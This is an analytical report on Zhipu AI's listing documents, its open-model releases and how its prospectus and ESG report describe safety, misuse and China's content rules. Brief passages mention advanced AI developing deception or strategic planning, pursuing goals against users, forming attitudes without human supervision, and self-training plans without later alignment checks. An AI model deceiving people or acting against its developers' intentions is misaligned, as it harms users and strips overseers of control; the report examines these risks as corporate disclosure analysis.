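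Supporters of open models reply that anyone can inspect them. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argued in March 2024 that openness makes verification and review easier. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 are a good example, and researchers can also study the model's internals without Zhipu's permission. Open models also keep a few companies or governments from controlling who may use advanced AI, which seems to be Tang's deeper concern.

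Inspection is a real benefit, but most of it happens after release, when it is too late to withhold the model. Zhang Hongjiang supported openness but also demanded that all future models undergo safety certification. Tang proposes no such check. The case for releasing a model also depends on what others can already do. GLM-5.2 lagged behind the best American models at hacking, so its release probably added limited danger. Releasing a system that had surpassed every competitor by training itself would be more dangerous, because defenders would have had no time to prepare.

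Zhipu has kept models closed before. Tang noted in his ICLR slides that ChatGLM-130B and GLM-4 were not open source and that users could access them only through the company's online interface. In the July letter he promises to make the most advanced capabilities open "as far as possible", which would allow Zhipu to keep models closed again. He does not explain what would count as too dangerous to release.

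## How do the listing documents describe safety, misuse and content risks?

Zhipu's listing documents describe AI risk mainly as a risk to Zhipu. In the prospectus of 30 December 2025, the company warned investors that it might never achieve AGI, that misuse of its technology could damage its reputation, and that it could face penalties under China's rules on AI-generated content. It also wrote that AI could have catastrophic consequences, but in the chapter on its business rather than in its warnings about AGI or misuse.

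### What a risk factor is for

Risk factors are warnings to investors about things that could hurt the company. Zhipu says that it considers the risks it lists material, that any of them could push down its share price, and that it cannot judge how likely they are. The warnings also protect Zhipu by making it harder for shareholders who lose money to argue that the company misled them.

The risk factors in a company's listing documents cover harm to the public only if it could hurt the company's business. If criminals used a GLM model to shut down a hospital's systems, for example, a risk factor would cover the lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators, but not the harm to patients. So if Zhipu leaves out a danger to the public, it is not necessarily denying that the danger exists.

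Zhipu's bar for listing a risk is low, however. The company warns that it had not registered the leases on 14 of its 18 rented properties, which could bring fines of up to 10,000 yuan each. It also warns of remote disasters such as Ebola, earthquakes and war, so an AI catastrophe could be listed even though it is speculative, unlike the lease breaches.

### AGI as an investment that might fail

In its one risk factor about AGI, Zhipu warns that AGI may never be achieved. The company says it expects AI research to get there eventually, but that further breakthroughs "may prove exceptionally difficult or unattainable". If progress stalls, the commercial benefits may not justify its spending. Zhipu spent 1.59 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, more than eight times its revenue.

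The prospectus sets out a five-stage roadmap to AGI, much like the one Zhang Peng described to Fang Sanwen. Zhipu says it has built models for the first three stages, up to self-learning. In the fourth, "self-perception", machines develop their own attitudes and emotions "without human supervision", and in the fifth they become conscious. Zhipu warns investors that it cannot guarantee that it will reach the last two.

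The listing documents do not warn investors about what might happen if Zhipu completed its roadmap. Machines that form attitudes without supervision could form some that conflict with their developers' intentions. The roadmap places alignment in the second stage, before the machines start to teach themselves, and includes no later check that they remain aligned.

The prospectus also contained a precursor to Tang Jie's self-training plan of July 2026. Zhipu told investors that it would work on "self-refinement and self-evolution paradigms" and eventually wanted to build a superintelligent assistant for everyone. It planned to allocate about 70 per cent of the offering's net proceeds, or HK$2.9 billion, to research on general-purpose models, and the rest to its online model platform, partnerships and investments, and working capital. None of these headings mentions safety, although the research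 money could pay for some safety work.

### The warning in the business chapter

In the business chapter, Zhipu writes that machines which simulate human intelligence carry profound risks, and that AI could cause serious harm and even catastrophe if people handle it badly. The company says it must therefore treat AI with extreme caution. It calls safety its first priority and cites its signing of the Seoul commitments as evidence.

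This is a stronger warning than Zhang or Tang has usually given in his own words, and Zhipu made it to investors, who had little reason to demand it. But the passage is vague about what the catastrophe might be. It describes AI reaching into every part of society and private life, and the specific harm it emphasizes is the erosion of cultural diversity. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

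Zhipu also promises humility, saying that AI will raise questions the company cannot yet answer and that it will admit, correct and learn from its mistakes. Correcting mistakes afterwards works when a chatbot gives bad advice, but a developer may not get the chance to correct a catastrophic one, which is why the Seoul commitments ask companies to set risk thresholds in advance.

The passage introduces principles on AI safety and ethics, which also include fairness, transparency and environmental sustainability. A few months later, Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had not published a safety framework, so it evidently does not regard these principles as one.

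### Misuse, in standard wording

The main risk factor on misuse concerns "any flaws or misuse of AI technologies", whether by Zhipu or by others. Zhipu warns that third parties might use the technology for inappropriate purposes or apply it in biased ways. People might sue over their privacy or personality rights, customers might turn away from AI, and regulators might intervene. Zhipu says it cannot assure investors that its measures against misuse "will always be effective". This is a fair description of its position, especially for models that anyone can download, which the risk factor does not mention.

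Much of this wording is standard. A Chinese maker of AI infrastructure software used nearly the same heading in a draft Hong Kong filing in 2026, with "inappropriate usage" in place of "misuse". MiniMax, another Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments, has a very similar heading in its draft prospectus. All three companies warn of "inappropriate, abusive or premature usage" of AI and say it could put off customers and attract bad publicity. Zhipu's risk factor is therefore poor evidence of what its leaders think about misuse.

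MiniMax goes further in a separate risk factor on what it calls the inherent safety risks of AI. It lists deepfakes, disinformation and more sophisticated phishing attacks. It warns that chatbots might encourage self-harm or make vulnerable users emotionally dependent, and notes that people have already sued other AI companies over such cases. It also says that advanced systems could develop unexpected abilities, "such as strategic planning or deception", or pursue goals that conflict with the interests of users or society. It adds that competitive pressure could make these dangers worse.

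Zhipu discloses nothing comparable in its risk factors on research, commercialisation or operations, where one would expect it. This is probably partly because the two companies have different customers. MiniMax sells directly to consumers, and Apple removed an earlier version of MiniMax's Talkie app from the App Store in some places for about two months. Zhipu earns most of its money from companies and public bodies, so it is less likely to be sued over a teenager who becomes emotionally dependent on its products.

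That does not explain why Zhipu left out deception and misaligned goals. It has pursued AGI since its founding and tells investors that it wants machines with attitudes of their own. A Chinese AI company can discuss such dangers in a Hong Kong listing document, as MiniMax did. But MiniMax presents them as threats to its reputation and finances, and it has not published a safety framework either, so its better disclosure does not prove that it manages the risks better.

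The same parts of Zhipu's risk factors do not mention weapons, even though the US Commerce Department had already put the company on its Entity List, saying that its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu discusses the Entity List decision at length as a trade problem that also kept American investors out of its share offering, but does not explain there why the department acted.

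The risk factor on computer systems has a similar gap. Zhipu warns that hackers could disrupt its services or use its computing power without permission, but does not mention the theft of unreleased model weights, which it promised in Seoul to protect.

### What China's content rules require

Zhipu is more specific about regulation. It singles out the interim measures on generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other ministries issued in July 2023. The measures affect a company that launches a public chatbot in China at several points:

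1. While training the model, the company must use and process its data lawfully.
2. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must apply for a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this includes public chatbots.
3. Once the service is running, the company has the responsibilities of a content producer. It answers for what the model writes, much as a publisher answers for its articles. It must also protect personal information and take effective steps to make the output accurate and reliable.
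4. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the model from producing it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the matter to the authorities.

The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values", so they cover political speech as well as fraud or violence. Separate rules, in force since January 2023, apply to synthetic media such as deepfakes.

Zhipu says it cannot be sure that regulators will always consider its compliance sufficient. It says a breach could have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences", which it does not specify there. In another risk factor, on licences and filings, it says regulators could confiscate the revenue from a service that lacks the necessary approvals, fine the company, or restrict or stop its operations. These penalties give Zhipu a much stronger incentive to comply than it has under the Seoul commitments,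 which carry no penalties.

However, the measures regulate the content a service provides to the public, and they exempt models that an organisation develops or uses without offering to the public in China. A bank that runs a GLM model only for its own staff would probably be exempt. So would a powerful model that Zhipu was still training, although companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to assess risks during training too, as appropriate. A model could also give only lawful answers in a security assessment and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

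### A hallucination rate as evidence of security

Under the heading "Secure", Zhipu claims that its products offer "unparalleled security and reliability". Its evidence is that a model called GLM-4-9B had a hallucination rate of 1.3 per cent, one of the lowest among leading models. Zhipu takes the figure from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025.

The figure comes from quite a narrow test. A language model summarises a set of documents, and a second program, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, checks each summary for claims that the document does not support. At a rate of 1.3 per cent, about 13 summaries in 1,000 fail the check. The figure is useful to a customer who wants reliable summaries of contracts or medical notes.

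The test does not measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, resists jailbreaks or protects confidential data, so it provides little evidence about security in the usual sense. For example, a model that faithfully summarised a guide to making a nerve agent would pass.

The figure also comes from a small model with about nine billion parameters, while GLM-4.5, Zhipu's flagship at the time, has 355 billion. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Zhipu reports hallucination rates of 9.3 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air and 9.5 per cent for GLM-4.6, both released in 2025. Those rates were measured with a newer version of the evaluation program, so they do not prove that the newer models hallucinate seven times as often. But customers were more likely to buy the newer models, and Zhipu used the lower figure for its claim about security.

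Zhipu says it first trains its models on instructions and responses written by people. Reviewers then rate the models' answers for safety, accuracy, usefulness and relevance. Zhipu uses these ratings to train a reward model, which scores further answers and steers the main model towards the kind reviewers prefer. The company also says it tests its models with prompts designed to make them fail, releases updates to a small group of users first, and tracks how often its safety measures are triggered.

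These methods are sensible and widely used, but Zhipu gives no safety results from them. A gradual release also offers little protection for open-weight models, because the first people to download a model can share it with everyone else.

Zhipu had 657 research and development staff in June 2025, according to the prospectus. The prospectus profiles six research leaders and does not list safety among the specialties of any of them. But it says Zhipu set up a laboratory with Tsinghua and Peking universities to work on subjects including superintelligence, security and ethical alignment.

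### The reports of spring 2026

Zhipu next reported to investors at length on 31 March 2026, in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. There, Zhipu gave a formula in which the commercial value of AGI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the scale of token consumption. Tokens are small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers often pay by the token. By this formula, Zhipu gains by making its models more capable and by getting people to use them more.

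The business review and outlook do not discuss misuse or the dangers of advanced AI, which is unsurprising in a document about financial results. But some of the plans they describe have obvious safety implications. Zhipu expects AI to become a "digital engineer" that plans its own work and improves through repeated attempts. It also wants GLM to become the core of a new kind of operating system, in which the model interprets vague requests and controls the computer's resources. An attacker who hijacked that model could do far more damage than one who hijacked a chatbot.

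Zhipu can monitor only its own service, so its safeguards could become more useful as customers move to its cloud. The share of revenue from installations on customers' own infrastructure fell from 84.5 per cent in 2024 to 73.7 per cent in 2025, while the share from its cloud service rose. However, these figures exclude free downloads of its open models.

Zhipu says much more about safety in its first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), published on 19 April. The report describes an ethics committee that reviews models before development and before launch, and oversees the rules for updating and retiring them. The Future of Life Institute found no clear governance structure at Zhipu in its July index, and this committee is at least part of one. But Zhipu does not say who sits on the committee, what standard models have to meet or whether the committee has ever rejected one.

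The listing documents' most detailed passages are about content. Zhipu has a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms and combines automated filtering with human review. It gives extra weight to mainstream media in its training data to promote "positive values". Its data labelers follow rules that reflect core socialist values. These practices closely match the 2023 measures.

Filters of this kind can keep a chatbot away from banned subjects, but they are less suited to catching dangerous requests written in ordinary technical language. A list of sensitive terms would probably have missed many of the hacking tasks that GLM-5.2 carried out for CAISI, since the tasks stated no malicious purpose.

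The *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* is more specific about misuse than the prospectus. Zhipu says its filters are meant to stop people from using its models for cyberattacks or to produce terrorist content. It also sets "red lines" that prohibit using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons or for surveillance that violates citizens' privacy.

Zhipu's prohibitions restrict what customers may do with a model, whereas the red lines in the Seoul commitments limit how dangerous a model may become. Zhipu says it enforces the prohibitions through user agreements and technical restrictions. Neither does much about people who download the weights, who may never have signed a user agreement. The ban on privacy-violating surveillance also depends on who decides what counts as a violation, which Zhipu does not explain.

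The wording on safety changed between December and April. Zhipu named specific kinds of misuse and described an internal review process, but in its sections on ethics and security it set no thresholds and did not repeat its warning of catastrophe.

In June 2026 Zhipu announced plans to also list in Shanghai, which would require another prospectus with its own risk factors. The risk factors in the Hong Kong prospectus were written before GLM-5.2, CAISI's tests and Tang's plan to let AI systems rewrite their own code. If Zhipu reused the old wording in Shanghai, it would warn investors that self-improving AI might fail, but not about the risks it would pose if it worked.
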